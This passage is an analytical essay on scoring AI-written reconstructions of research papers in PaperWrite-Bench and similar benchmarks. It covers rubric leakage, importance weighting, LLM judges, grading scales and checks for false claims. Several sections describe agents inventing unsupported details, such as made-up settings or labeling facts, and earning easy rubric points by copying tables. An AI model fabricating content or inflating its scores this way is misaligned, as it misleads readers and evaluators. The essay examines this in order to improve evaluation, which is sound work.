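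Reconstruction leaks a lot of the rubric's content by PaperGym's standard. The overview and the rubric both come from the whole source paper, and an OpenAI model picked out the important points for each. EgoLife's standard overview contains essentially all of the Benchmark Construction element, including the six participants, the seven days, the EgoHouse and the sensors. It also names the two parts of EgoButler and explains their roles, which is most of what the Method element requires. It supplies much of the Abstract and Introduction elements and some of the results for Experiment. Only the Related Work element is almost entirely missing, since the overview criticises existing datasets in general terms and gives no history. These six elements are all of high importance, so the leak is probably smaller across the full rubric.

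The agent's other materials also reveal content that the rubric checks. For example, the rubric may require the Introduction to include a paragraph on the paper's structure, and an agent can write that paragraph from the headings in its template.

The scores fit this pattern. All five agent configurations that Miyai and colleagues tested scored highest on the Abstract and lowest on Related Work. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, the best overall, averaged 4.37 on the Abstract and 3.08 on Related Work. The leak is only one possible explanation. Abstracts are also short and formulaic, and a related-work section depends heavily on which papers its authors chose to discuss.

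Leakage matters less here than in a test of planning, where a criterion that repeats the question can't measure what a model can devise. Reconstruction is meant to test writing from notes, so an agent that omits the six volunteers when they are in its notes has done the task badly. Agents also differ in how well they use their notes. In the 12-paper trial with longer overviews, Claude Code's coverage score rose from 3.83 to 4.17 with Sonnet 4.6, but only from 3.49 to 3.64 with the older Sonnet 4.

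Removing every leaked element would create a worse problem, because some of the remaining elements would require information the agent never had. For example, Yang and colleagues collected the glasses every three hours to upload the recordings. An element about this would be specific and easy to check, but neither version of the overview mentions it. Unless the detail was in the code or the tables, an agent could only guess it, and a benchmark that also counts invented facts shouldn't encourage guessing.

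A better approach would be to label each element by where the agent could have found its content. PaperGym's leakage test could do most of this labeling, with the overview in place of the question, and a second pass could cover the tables, figures, bibliography and code. Elements stated in the overview would measure how reliably an agent carries information from the overview into its paper. Elements that depend on the other materials would measure whether it can read a results table or a piece of code and describe it correctly. The evaluator could drop any element that the materials don't support.

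An easier check would be to give the judge the overview as if it were the generated paper. The best configuration averaged 3.86 out of 5, which would be much less impressive if the overview alone scored 3. Miyai and colleagues do not report this baseline.

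## Weighting elements by importance

Some elements of a rubric matter much more than others, but a plain average weights them all equally. For example, the week-long recording is central to the EgoLife dataset, while the make of the glasses is a minor detail. If the rubric had an element for each, a reconstruction that left out the make of the glasses would lose as many points as one that left out the recording.

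When all criteria have equal weight, minor ones can outweigh the one that matters most. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of France. One answer correctly names Paris, and another is wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing. The wrong answer scores higher because the style criteria together count for more than the one about correctness. Overlapping criteria cause a similar problem, since three criteria that reward the same recommendation triple its value. Equal weights are still the usual choice in rubric-based grading, according to *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026).

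### The weighted average

The standard remedy is to multiply each element's score by a weight, add up the results and divide by the total weight:

- weighted score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here s₁ is the first element's score and w₁ is its weight. Dividing by the total weight, or normalising, keeps the result on the original scale, so elements scored from 1 to 5 give an overall score between 1 and 5. If all the weights are equal, the formula gives the plain average. If elements can only pass (1) or fail (0), it gives the passed elements' share of the total weight.

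Suppose the rubric for the paper on cracks in bridges has eight elements. Two are of high importance (how the program finds cracks and how accurate it is), two are medium, and four are low, such as the camera model. High, medium and low elements have weights of 3, 2 and 1. Text A explains the method and the accuracy fully but omits the minor details. Text B includes every minor detail but barely mentions the method or the accuracy.

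| | Each high element | Each medium element | Each low element | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2.50 | 3.29 |
| Text B | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3.75 | 3.14 |

Text A's weighted sum is 3 × (5 + 5) + 2 × (3 + 3) + 1 × (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 46, and Text B's is 44. Dividing by the total weight of 14 gives weighted averages of 3.29 and 3.14. This reverses the ranking from the plain average, which puts Text B well ahead. Anyone who wanted to know what the study did would probably agree with the weighted ranking.

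### Weights from experts

The most direct way to set weights is to ask an expert. In *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of research agents on practical questions from daily life and work, experts wrote 4,014 pass-or-fail criteria for 203 tasks and gave each criterion a weight between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.1. A task has about 20 criteria, few enough for an expert to compare them all. PaperBench's rubrics average more than 400 bottom-level requirements, too many for anyone to weight consistently.

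Starace and colleagues avoid this problem by weighting each requirement only against its siblings, the other parts of the same larger requirement. They set the weights by hand, according to importance rather than how hard a requirement is to implement. In the rubric for FRE, for example, implementing the necessary methods has a weight of 3, and sorting rewards into 32 bins has a weight of 1. These weights can't be compared directly because the requirements are at different levels of the tree.

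The scoring starts at the bottom. An LLM judge gives each leaf (a requirement with no smaller parts) a 1 or a 0, and each larger requirement then gets the weighted average of its parts:

- score of a larger requirement = sum of (weight × score) over its parts ÷ sum of the parts' weights

The same calculation moves up the tree until it reaches the top, where the result is the submission's final score. A small tree for replicating the bridge paper might look like this:

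| Branch and its weight | Leaf and its weight | Result | Share of final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data (1) | Photographs prepared (1) | pass | 20% |
| Method (2) | Crack detector built correctly (2) | pass | 20% |
| Method (2) | Training settings correct (1) | fail | 10% |
| Method (2) | Photographs cropped correctly (1) | fail | 10% |
| Results (2) | Main accuracy reproduced (3) | pass | 30% |
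| Results (2) | Comparison with older detector reproduced (1) | fail | 10% |

Data scores 1. Method scores (2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 0) ÷ 4 = 0.5, and Results scores (3 × 1 + 1 × 0) ÷ 4 = 0.75. The final score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.75) ÷ 5 = 0.70. Half the leaves pass, but the submission gets 70% because it meets the most important requirements. A leaf's share of the final score is its share of the weight within its branch multiplied by the branch's share of the total weight. The crack detector's share is 2/4 × 2/5 = 20%.

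A tree also limits the effect of dividing one requirement more finely than another. If the rubric writer split the cropping leaf into ten smaller checks beneath it, cropping would still be worth 10%. In a flat list with equal weights, the same split would raise its share from one sixth to two thirds. This matters for PaperBench because checks on individual runs make up most of its largest rubric.

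Expert weights are still judgment calls, and Starace and colleagues concede that many other versions of their rubrics would be "no less valid". Scores also depend on what the rubric counts. Each leaf in PaperBench's rubrics checks whether the code is correct, whether it has run, or whether its results match the paper. Matching the results is the goal, and the other two kinds of leaf give partial credit. OpenAI's o1 scored 24.4% on the full benchmark but 43.4% on a cheaper version that grades only the code.

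### Weights from a language model

Experts are expensive, so reconstruction relies on a model to label each element's importance. GPT-5.4 drafts the elements for PaperWrite-Bench and labels each one high, medium or low. According to the prompt, a section would be "fundamentally incomplete" without a high element, a medium element is important but not critical, and a low one is nice to have.

Miyai and colleagues appear not to use these labels when calculating scores. They describe a section's score as the average across all its elements, including the items for figures and tables, and give no numerical weights. They mention the elements' "relative importance" on their project page but give no weighted formula there either. Under the published description, Text B would score higher than Text A, though only the evaluation code could confirm how the scores are calculated.

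The labels could still influence the scores indirectly. The judge's prompt shows each label beside the element's name without explaining how to use it, so the judge might be stricter about elements labeled "high". This would be a poor substitute for weighting, because a stricter judge lowers the score of a text that describes a central point imperfectly but gives no extra credit to one that describes it well. LIFESEARCH's judge also sees a label ("must have" or "nice to have") that doesn't enter the formula, but that formula includes numerical weights from experts.

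A plain average also gives elements implicit weights. Miyai and colleagues' overall score for each of the five agent configurations is within 0.01 of the mean of its six section scores, so the sections seem to count about equally. Abstracts have fewer elements than Method sections, so each abstract element is worth about 1.4 times as much as each Method element, even though it usually covers much less of the paper.

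Miyai and colleagues could easily add weights to the formula, but they would first need to check the importance labels. GPT-5.4 labeled even the EgoLife element about how the Introduction opens as high importance, though that is a matter of style. The labels also need to be selective, because weighting changes almost nothing if nearly every element is labeled high.

PaperOrchestra's benchmark applies a similar idea to references. Song and colleagues had a language model sort each original paper's references into two groups. Must-cite references are those the paper can't do without, such as those for its datasets, its metrics, the methods it builds on and the earlier systems it uses for comparison. The rest are good-to-cite references, which mostly provide background. The average CVPR paper has about 15 must-cite and 44 good-to-cite references.

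Instead of choosing weights, Song and colleagues report recall separately for each group, alongside an overall F1 score, which combines precision and recall. On the CVPR papers, with Gemini 3.1 Pro sorting the references, the results were:

| System | References per paper | Overall F1 | Must-cite recall | Good-to-cite recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 11.5 | 28.0% | 60.8% | 2.8% |
| PaperOrchestra | 48.0 | 29.7% | 63.6% | 15.9% |

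The single prompt and PaperOrchestra are almost level on F1 because the single prompt's few references are mostly obvious ones that the original paper also cites. The separate figures show that the single prompt finds nearly as many essential references as PaperOrchestra but almost none of the background ones. Readers can decide for themselves whether that background is worth another 36 references, which seems right because the answer depends on the paper's purpose.

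When an evaluator does want a single number, having a model compare criteria two at a time may work better than asking it to assign all the weights at once. Yang, Pan and colleagues have the model make each comparison in both orders, to cancel out any preference for the criterion it sees first. If the model picks the same criterion both times, that criterion should get a fixed multiple of the other's weight. Otherwise the two should get equal weight. A standard calculation (the principal eigenvector of the table of comparisons) turns these ratios into one set of weights. With a multiple of 2, a criterion that beats two equally important others gets half the total weight, and the others get a quarter each. If the comparisons are too inconsistent, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the model is shown its earlier reasons and repeats the comparisons.

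This method consistently beat equal weights and other weighting methods on six benchmarks that use a rubric to pick the better of two answers. It needs 182 queries per round for a section with 14 elements, but only once per rubric, since the same weights apply to every generated text. The researchers still have to choose the multiple arbitrarily.

*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* proposes a different kind of weight, based on how confident the judge is about each criterion. This could make scores more stable, but the easiest criteria to judge are often about format or length. Confidence weights used alone could therefore favor the same minor criteria that caused the problem in the Paris example.

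### Weights from several human texts

*Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau, 2004) introduced the Pyramid method, which derives weights from what people choose to include in a summary. Several people summarise the same material, and annotators mark the separate pieces of information in their summaries. The weight of each piece is the number of summaries that contain it. If four people summarise a report on a bridge closure and all four give the reason for it, the reason has a weight of 4, while a detail that only one of them includes has a weight of 1. The method is called Pyramid because there are usually few pieces with high weights at the top and many with low weights at the bottom.

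A new summary's score is the total weight of its pieces divided by the highest total possible for that number of pieces. Suppose the human summaries yield one piece of weight 4, two of weight 3 and many of weight 1. A summary with three pieces, weighing 4, 3 and 1, has a total of 8. The highest possible total for three pieces is 4 + 3 + 3 = 10, so the score is 0.8. Unlike the weighted average, this formula doesn't penalise brevity, so a summary with only the weight-4 piece would score 1. An evaluator of reconstructions should therefore use these weights but divide by the total weight of all the elements.

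The question-answering track of TREC, a long-running series of tests of search technology, used a simpler division at about the same time. For questions that asked for a definition or a short profile, assessors listed the relevant facts, called nuggets, and marked each as vital or okay. Only vital nuggets counted towards recall, whereas low elements in PaperWrite-Bench have the same weight as high ones. An okay nugget still increased the length an answer could reach before losing precision, so including it did no harm.

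Weighting elements by frequency spares anyone from having to assign importance scores, but reconstruction has only one source paper. The closest equivalent is how often an element is repeated within that paper, which section-by-section extraction already rewards unintentionally. Evaluators could also look at how later papers describe the source, but papers from 2025 and 2026 may not have enough citations yet.

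### What an average can hide

Averaging element scores lets minor elements make up for a missing central one. An Experiment section has 14.3 elements on average, so under equal weights, omitting one (a score of 1 instead of 5) lowers the section's score by only 0.28 and the overall score by about 0.05. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 4.00 on Experiment. A section could get that score by describing every element mostly correctly, or by describing three quarters of them perfectly and omitting the rest. Giving important elements more weight increases the penalty for omitting them, but high scores on enough minor ones can still offset it.

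The size of the weights can also decide the ranking, as it does for the two bridge texts:

| Weights (high, medium, low) | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.50 | 3.75 |
| 2, 1.5, 1 | 3.00 | 3.36 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3.29 | 3.14 |
| 5, 3, 1 | 3.60 | 2.90 |

Text A wins only if a high element counts more than about 2.7 times as much as a low one, and there is no principled reason to choose 3 rather than 2. Splitting one low element in two would also put Text B back ahead, by 3.27 to 3.13, with the weights still at 3, 2 and 1.

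Real rankings are probably more stable. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria and the judgments fixed and changed only how they combined the scores. Their baseline was a flat list in which a model rated each criterion's importance from 1 to 5. Switching to a tree, to weights derived from the judgments, or to both changed how often the rubric picked the better of two responses by less than 2 percentage points. This suggests that refining already reasonable weights makes little difference. It doesn't show that equal weights would do as well, because all four versions used weights of some kind.

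The likely reason is that a better text tends to be better on both major and minor points. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 outscored Codex with GPT-5.4 in all six sections of PaperWrite-Bench, so reweighting the sections could not reverse their ranking, although reweighting the elements within sections might. Rankings are less secure when overall scores are close. Claude Code's multi-agent version scored 3.82 overall and the single-agent version 3.86, but the multi-agent version led on Benchmark Construction, and doubling that section's weight would tie the two.

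An evaluator who doesn't want minor points to compensate for major ones can require every essential element. For example, the evaluator could pass only texts that score at least 4 on every high element, then rank those texts by their averages. Text A passes this test and Text B fails, whatever the weights. The rule is harsh, though, and magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a rubric has 20 high elements and the judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly marking down each one, even a perfect text has a 36% chance of passing.

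A softer rule is to cap the total. When Song and colleagues had a language model grade literature reviews from 0 to 100, they set strict caps and penalties for faults such as purely descriptive summaries and unsupported claims of novelty. A coverage cap could similarly limit a section to 3 out of 5 if a high-importance element is absent. A single mistake by the judge would still lower the score considerably, but it wouldn't fail the whole paper.

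The simplest improvement to PaperWrite-Bench would be to report a separate average for high-importance elements, as Song and colleagues do for must-cite references. The labels and element scores already exist, so this would require no new judging and no choice of weights. In the bridge example, Text A would average 5 on these elements and Text B would average 2, even though Text B has the higher plain average.

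## Scoring a generated section with an LLM judge

Every coverage score, weighted or not, combines the scores that an LLM judge gives to individual elements. Miyai and colleagues use GPT-5.4 as the judge. It grades one section at a time, scoring all of that section's elements at once.

### What the judge receives and returns

The judge's prompt contains the section's name, its rubric and the generated text, plus a note on which of the source's figures and tables are present. The prompt doesn't include the source paper, so the judge can only check details that are in the rubric.

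For each element, the judge returns the name, a score from 1 to 5 and a brief explanation. Suppose the Experiment rubric for the paper on cracks in bridges has three elements:

- Data: the section must state that the researchers trained the program on 6,000 photographs and tested it on 2,000.
- Comparison: the section must report that the program found 91% of the cracks and an older detector found 78%.
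- Weakness: the section must report that the program misses more cracks when the concrete is wet.

Here are the five levels of the scale, with a sentence that might earn each score for the comparison element.

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Fully and accurately described | "The program found 91% of the cracks, and the older detector found 78%." |
| 4 | Mostly described, with some details missing or slightly imprecise | "The program found 91% of the cracks, more than the older detector." |
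| 3 | Partially described, with significant gaps or vagueness | "The program did better than the older detector." |
| 2 | Barely mentioned | "We also ran an older detector." |
| 1 | Absent | (nothing) |

Suppose the generated section reads: "We trained the program on 6,000 photographs and tested it on 2,000 more. It did better than the older detector." The judge should give it 5 for the data, 3 for the comparison and 1 for the weakness, for an average of 3.

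Another judge could reasonably give this a 4 instead of a 3, because the section makes the main point of the comparison and omits only the numbers. The scale also has no level for an element that is present but plainly wrong. A 5 requires correct details, and a 4 allows slight imprecision. If the section wrongly claimed that the program found 71% of the cracks, the judge would have to decide how much to deduct.

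The order of the score and the explanation may matter too. Miyai and colleagues' format puts the score first. A language model writes its reply from beginning to end, so the explanation can't change the score. Wang and colleagues' prompt for the PaperGym judge requires the reason first. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *RubricEval* that explicit reasoning makes judges more accurate. The effect of the order could be small for a model like GPT-5.4, which can reason before it starts its reply, but swapping the two fields would have no downside.

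### Figures and tables

Figures and tables count as separate items in a section's plain average. If the generated paper refers to a figure in the same section as the source does, the figure automatically gets a 5. If the reference is in a different section, a language model scores how well the figure fits its context, from 1 to 5. A figure that the generated paper never refers to gets a 1.

The software pairs each table in the source with one in the generated paper by comparing their LaTeX labels, then their captions. If neither matches, a language model pairs them. The model then scores each pair from 1 to 5, based on whether the numbers, structure and content agree, and gives a missing table a 1.

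Figures and tables earn easy points because the agent already has the figure files and the LaTeX source of the tables. It can get full marks for copying in a table unchanged and for mentioning a figure in one vague sentence. If a section has 12 text elements that average 3.5 and three figures and tables that each get a 5, its score rises to 3.8. Miyai and colleagues don't report the scores for figures and tables separately, so the published scores may overstate how well the agents write.

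Leaving out a table can also lower the score on more than one item. The judge's prompt requires it to lower the score of any element that depends on a missing figure or table. If a section reports the 91% and the 78% in a sentence but omits the results table, it gets a 1 for the table and probably also loses marks on the comparison element, even though a reader would have both numbers.

### How well the agents did

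Since an absent element scores 1, an empty section would also average 1, which looks like 20% on a five-point scale. To see how much of the available range a score covers, subtract 1 and divide by 4:

- share of range = (score − 1) ÷ 4

The best overall score, 3.86, is therefore about 72% of the range, not 77%, and the worst, 3.26, is about 57%, not 65%. *ResearchFlow-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of automated research, avoids this problem by rating items from 0 to 4 and dividing by 4. It also gives no score when the judge's reply is malformed, so a technical failure doesn't look like a bad paper.

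The coverage results on PaperWrite-Bench were:

| Section | Codex, GPT-5 | Codex, GPT-5.4 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code (multi-agent), Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 4.00 | 4.06 | 4.10 | 4.37 | 4.28 |
| Introduction | 3.58 | 3.87 | 3.88 | 4.12 | 4.05 |
| Related Work | 2.32 | 2.72 | 2.48 | 3.08 | 3.07 |
| Method | 2.89 | 3.51 | 3.23 | 3.69 | 3.62 |
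| Benchmark Construction | 3.25 | 3.79 | 3.63 | 3.84 | 3.99 |
| Experiment | 3.53 | 3.64 | 3.66 | 4.00 | 3.97 |
| Overall | 3.26 | 3.59 | 3.49 | 3.86 | 3.82 |
| Share of range | 57% | 65% | 62% | 72% | 71% |

With the newer models, Codex's score rose by about 8% of the scoring range and Claude Code's by about 9%. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 led Codex with GPT-5.4 by the most on Related Work and Experiment (0.36 points each) and by almost nothing on Benchmark Construction.

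In the 12-paper trial, the longer overview raised the score of Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 from 71% of the range to 79%, so some of the shortfall comes from missing information.

Related Work is the weakest section. The best score is 52% of the range, and Codex with GPT-5 scored 33%. The agents left out much of the bibliography they were given. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 cited 58% of the works that the source cites, Codex with GPT-5.4 cited 43%, and the two older models cited about a quarter. The writing prompt may be part of the reason, because its instructions are to search the bibliography for relevant authors or citation keys and not to read it all at once. An agent will probably miss any line of research it doesn't think to search for. Giving the agent a short list of all the titles would be an easy way to test this.

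Coverage also varied by field, from 3.47 for multimedia papers to 3.77 for natural language processing papers, with machine learning (3.58) and computer vision (3.63) in between. Miyai and colleagues suggest that language papers are easier to reconstruct because they focus more on findings and have fewer complex formulas. That is plausible, but the benchmark has only four language papers and five multimedia papers, so one or two unusual papers could account for the difference.

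All these models are now out of date. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) gives release dates of 17 February 2026 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 March for GPT-5.4, and also tests successors from September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In April, Miyai and colleagues' project page listed only the original five configurations, and no scores for newer models seem to have come out since. Current models would probably do better, given the gains between earlier versions, but nobody has shown by how much.

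To keep scores comparable, later tests should use GPT-5.4 as the judge again or rescore the old papers with any new judge. In *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026), two judges scored the same saved texts on a set of writing tests. One model averaged 47.6 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge and 63.4 with Seed 2.0 Pro. If the judge changed between two sets of results, a gap that large could easily be mistaken for an improvement in writing.

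### Five levels or yes and no

Many rubrics allow only a yes or no for each criterion. PaperGym's judge, for example, gives no credit for a criterion if anything important is missing. Under that rule, the bridge passage would get no credit for mentioning the comparison. It would meet one element of three and score 33%, compared with 50% of the range on the five-point scale.

The argument for yes-or-no scoring is that LLM judges and people agree more often when they use it. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark of research agents, compared three LLM judges with human annotators. Their agreement was 0.72 to 0.76 with two options and 0.53 to 0.57 with three, measured by an F1 score averaged over the options. *ResearchRubrics* concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell answers apart. The comparison is a little unfair to partial credit. If the options were evenly split,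 random guessing would score about 0.5 with two and 0.33 with three, so some of the gap would exist however good the judge was. The F1 score also counts a near miss as a complete miss.

On graded scales, LLM judges often miss the reference grade by one level. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, present open-source software for rubric grading that supports yes/no, graded and unordered categorical criteria. They tested it on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. On factual accuracy, the one yes/no criterion, the judge matched the reference label 87% of the time. On the four graded criteria, it matched exactly 38% to 58% of the time and was within one level 85% to 93% of the time. They warn against treating these results as a comparison of formats, because the criteria also differ in content. Whether a reply is accurate may be easier to judge than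 whether it is satisfying.

Some evidence also supports a scale of about five points. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), twelve graduate students and several language models scored the same items on three numerical scales, and they agreed best on the 0-to-5 scale. All three scales allowed fractions, so the study supports a short scale over a longer one but doesn't test yes-or-no scoring.

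Whether a yes-or-no score or a five-level scale is better depends on how the elements are written. For an element with a single fact, such as the number of volunteers, yes or no is clearer and loses almost no information. Five levels are better for elements that combine several facts, as many of PaperWrite-Bench's do. Errors of one level also matter less in an average over dozens of elements, unless most go in the same direction.

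### One element at a time or the whole rubric

PaperBench's judge, which Starace and colleagues call SimpleJudge, makes a separate call for each of the rubric's bottom-level requirements. Each call includes the paper, the full rubric, the requirement and the agent's submission. A submission is often too long for the model to read at once, so the judge first ranks the files by relevance and reads only the top ten. The requirement determines which files the judge can choose from. When the requirement is to match a result, for instance, the judge sees the output files but not the source code. In each call, the judge decides yes or no on whether the submission meets the requirement.

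Grading each requirement separately is thorough but expensive. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, grading one submission took about 50 million input tokens (word fragments) and cost about $66 at early-2025 prices. With about 416 requirements per paper, that is roughly 120,000 tokens and 16 cents per requirement, though much of the text is the same in every call. The version of the benchmark that grades only code cost about $10 per submission. Using the larger o1 as the judge cost $830 and raised agreement with human graders only from an F1 of 0.83 to 0.84. By comparison, Starace and colleagues found that an expert would need tens of hours to grade one submission.

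Miyai and colleagues' judge needs at most six calls to grade the text of a whole paper, while grading each element separately would take about 79. But when a judge grades elements together, its assessment of one may affect its score for another. Pan and colleagues looked for this kind of problem in tests of whether a model's response follows its instructions, and found that judges were more accurate when they checked one requirement at a time than when they checked the whole list at once.

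A RAND report found less benefit. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of using a rubric with an LLM judge:

- Single rubric: the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score.
- List of items: the judge answers yes or no for each item in a separate call, and the software adds up the answers.
- Criteria decomposition: a language model first breaks the rubric into weighted sub-criteria.
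- Metaprompting: a language model first rewrites the rubric to be more detailed.
- Prompt optimisation: software adjusts the prompt to reduce errors on synthetic examples.

They tested these on student essays, attempts to get harmful answers from chatbots, biology questions, and records of AI agents ordering DNA. The single rubric did best overall. The more elaborate methods often made the grades worse, and the researchers suspect that prompt optimisation fitted the synthetic examples too closely.

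The results for the list of items were more mixed. On the biology questions, which had between 1 and 22 items each, the average distance from the experts' scores, as a percentage of the scale, was:

| Judge | Single rubric | List of items |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% |

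Separate calls helped the smaller models and slightly hurt the larger ones. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to apply many criteria at once. But most of these differences are within the margin of error, and on the DNA records the list of items was worse for all five models.

The RAND comparison applies only loosely to reconstruction. Its single-rubric judge gives one overall score, whereas Miyai and colleagues' judge reads the whole rubric and scores every element. RAND also didn't test reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and all the judges it did test are now old.

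Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested something closer to the choice that Miyai and colleagues faced. They had three recent LLM judges, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, grade the same texts both ways, giving a separate verdict on each criterion each time. They mainly wanted to know whether much cheaper classifiers could replace LLM judges, and found that they often could, whichever way the judges graded. This is only indirect evidence, but it suggests that the choice matters less with current models than it did with older ones.

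Grading a section's 10 to 15 elements together therefore seems reasonable for a strong judge. An evaluator could check this by rescoring a small sample of sections one element at a time and seeing whether the agents' ranking changes.

### One judge or several

Miyai and colleagues rely on a single judge, while *ReFigBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can rebuild scientific figures as editable PowerPoint slides, uses two. It scored all 10,000 slides three times with GPT-5.4 and three times with Qwen3.6-27B, a model from another company. The repeats show how much the scores vary by chance, and the second judge shows how much they depend on the choice of model.

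Changing the judge often affects the level of the scores more than the ranking. In another Autorubric test, two judges scored three commercial research agents on how much of an expert rubric they covered. Both ranked Gemini's agent first, OpenAI's second and Grok's third. But OpenAI's agent scored 0.62 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 0.77 with Gemini 3 Flash, and the gap between the top two agents was statistically significant only with Sonnet. Claims about which agent covers more are therefore safer than claims about exactly how much each one covers, especially if the agents' scores are far apart.

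Having several judges vote showed no large benefit when Rao and Callison-Burch tested it on the chatbot conversations. Combining three or five verdicts from the same model raised Gemini 3 Flash's exact accuracy by about one percentage point at most and lowered GPT-5.4-nano's by two to four. A panel of Gemini, GPT-5.4-nano and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B was right 57% of the time, compared with 60% for Gemini alone. The researchers ran each setup only once, so the small differences could be due to chance.

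LLM judges tend to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the errors that each classifier had made most confidently. More than 85% of the LLM judges' verdicts on those items repeated the classifier's error, whereas independent mistakes would have matched about half the time. On graded criteria, the judges also agreed with one another more than with the human labels. More expensive models from the same companies repeated the errors too.

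Disagreement between judges is a sign that the majority verdict may be wrong. When all four of Pan and colleagues' judges gave the same verdict, it was right 96.6% of the time. When they disagreed, the majority was right only 69.5% of the time, while the best single judge, OpenAI's o3, was right 79.9% of the time. Having two more models read the judges' explanations and agree on a verdict raised accuracy to 85.4%.

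For reconstruction, a second judge is probably most useful for finding the elements that need a human check. A model from another company could score the same sections, and people could review elements whose two scores differ by two or more levels. They should also check a sample of the elements on which the judges agree, because both judges can make the same mistake.

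## Detecting false and unsupported statements

A coverage score can't detect invented content, because the judge only looks for the elements on its list. Suppose a reconstruction of the paper on cracks in bridges adds that the program also found 88% of the cracks in tunnels. If the source paper never mentions tunnels, no element does either, and the score stays the same. Invented content can even raise the score. If an element requires "the training settings" without giving their values, a reconstruction that makes up settings will probably score higher than one that omits them.

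Miyai and colleagues therefore run a separate check that starts from the claims in the generated paper instead of the rubric.

### The two-stage check

In the first stage, GPT-5.4 reads one generated section alongside the whole source paper. The prompt tells it to extract every concrete claim it can verify, such as a number, a result or a description of the method, and to ignore style. It labels each claim as supported, neutral or contradictory and briefly explains why. A claim counts as supported if it follows logically from the source paper, even if the paper never states it. GPT-5.4 also rates each contradictory claim as major if it would mislead a reader, or minor, which includes imprecise wording and small rounding errors.

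In the bridge paper, the program found 91% of the cracks and an older detector found 78%. Here is how the check would probably label five claims from a reconstruction.

| Claim | Likely label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The program found 13 percentage points more of the cracks than the older detector. | Supported | 91 − 78 = 13 |
| Engineers often inspect bridges by eye. | Neutral | General background |
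| The program finds practically every crack. | Contradictory (minor) | Overstates 91% |
| The older detector found 87% of the cracks. | Contradictory (major) | Wrong number |
| Three engineers labeled the photographs and agreed on 94% of them. | Neutral | The source paper doesn't describe the labeling |

The last claim is pure invention, but it gets the same label as the harmless remark about inspections.

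In the second stage, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 re-examines all the contradictory claims in a single run. It can search the source paper's files and code but not change them. For each claim, it receives the first stage's explanation and severity, and either confirms the contradiction or changes the label to supported or neutral. This removes false alarms with little compute. The second stage can't find errors the first stage missed, because the agent only receives claims that GPT-5.4 flagged.

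Sonnet 4.6 also wrote some of the papers it checks here. If it is lenient towards its own writing, the true totals for those papers are higher than reported, so leniency can't explain why Codex did better.

### Where the contradictions are

The average numbers of major contradictions per paper were as follows, with the coverage scores for comparison.

| Section | Codex, GPT-5 | Codex, GPT-5.4 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code (multi-agent), Sonnet 4.6 |
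|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Introduction | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Related Work | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Method | 3.8 | 1.3 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| Benchmark Construction | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Experiment | 3.4 | 0.9 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Total | 10.2 | 3.0 | 12.0 | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| Coverage score | 3.26 | 3.59 | 3.49 | 3.86 | 3.82 |

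Method and Experiment account for about 80% of the contradictions from Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and 73% of those from Codex with GPT-5.4. Related Work has the lowest coverage but few contradictions, so the agents mostly left out earlier research rather than describing it wrongly. The figures for Benchmark Construction look low partly because they seem to be averages over all 51 papers, only 19 of which introduce a benchmark.

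Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 ranks first of five on coverage but fourth on avoiding contradictions, while Codex with GPT-5.4 ranks third on coverage and has by far the fewest contradictions. This contrast depends heavily on one configuration, since Codex with GPT-5 has the lowest coverage and almost as many contradictions as Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Across fields, the two measures tend to improve together. Natural language processing papers had the highest coverage and the fewest contradictions (6.0), and multimedia papers had the lowest coverage and the most contradictions (10.7), though both groups are small.

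The two printed reconstructions of PINO, the paper on generating group movements, show how Codex kept its error total down. PINO repeatedly adjusts its starting noise until the movements meet certain conditions. Claude Code gave half the correct number of steps and a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 0.01, where the source has 0.003. Codex avoided the first error by looking up the number of steps in the released code, which it cited, and the second by leaving the learning rate out of its description of the procedure.

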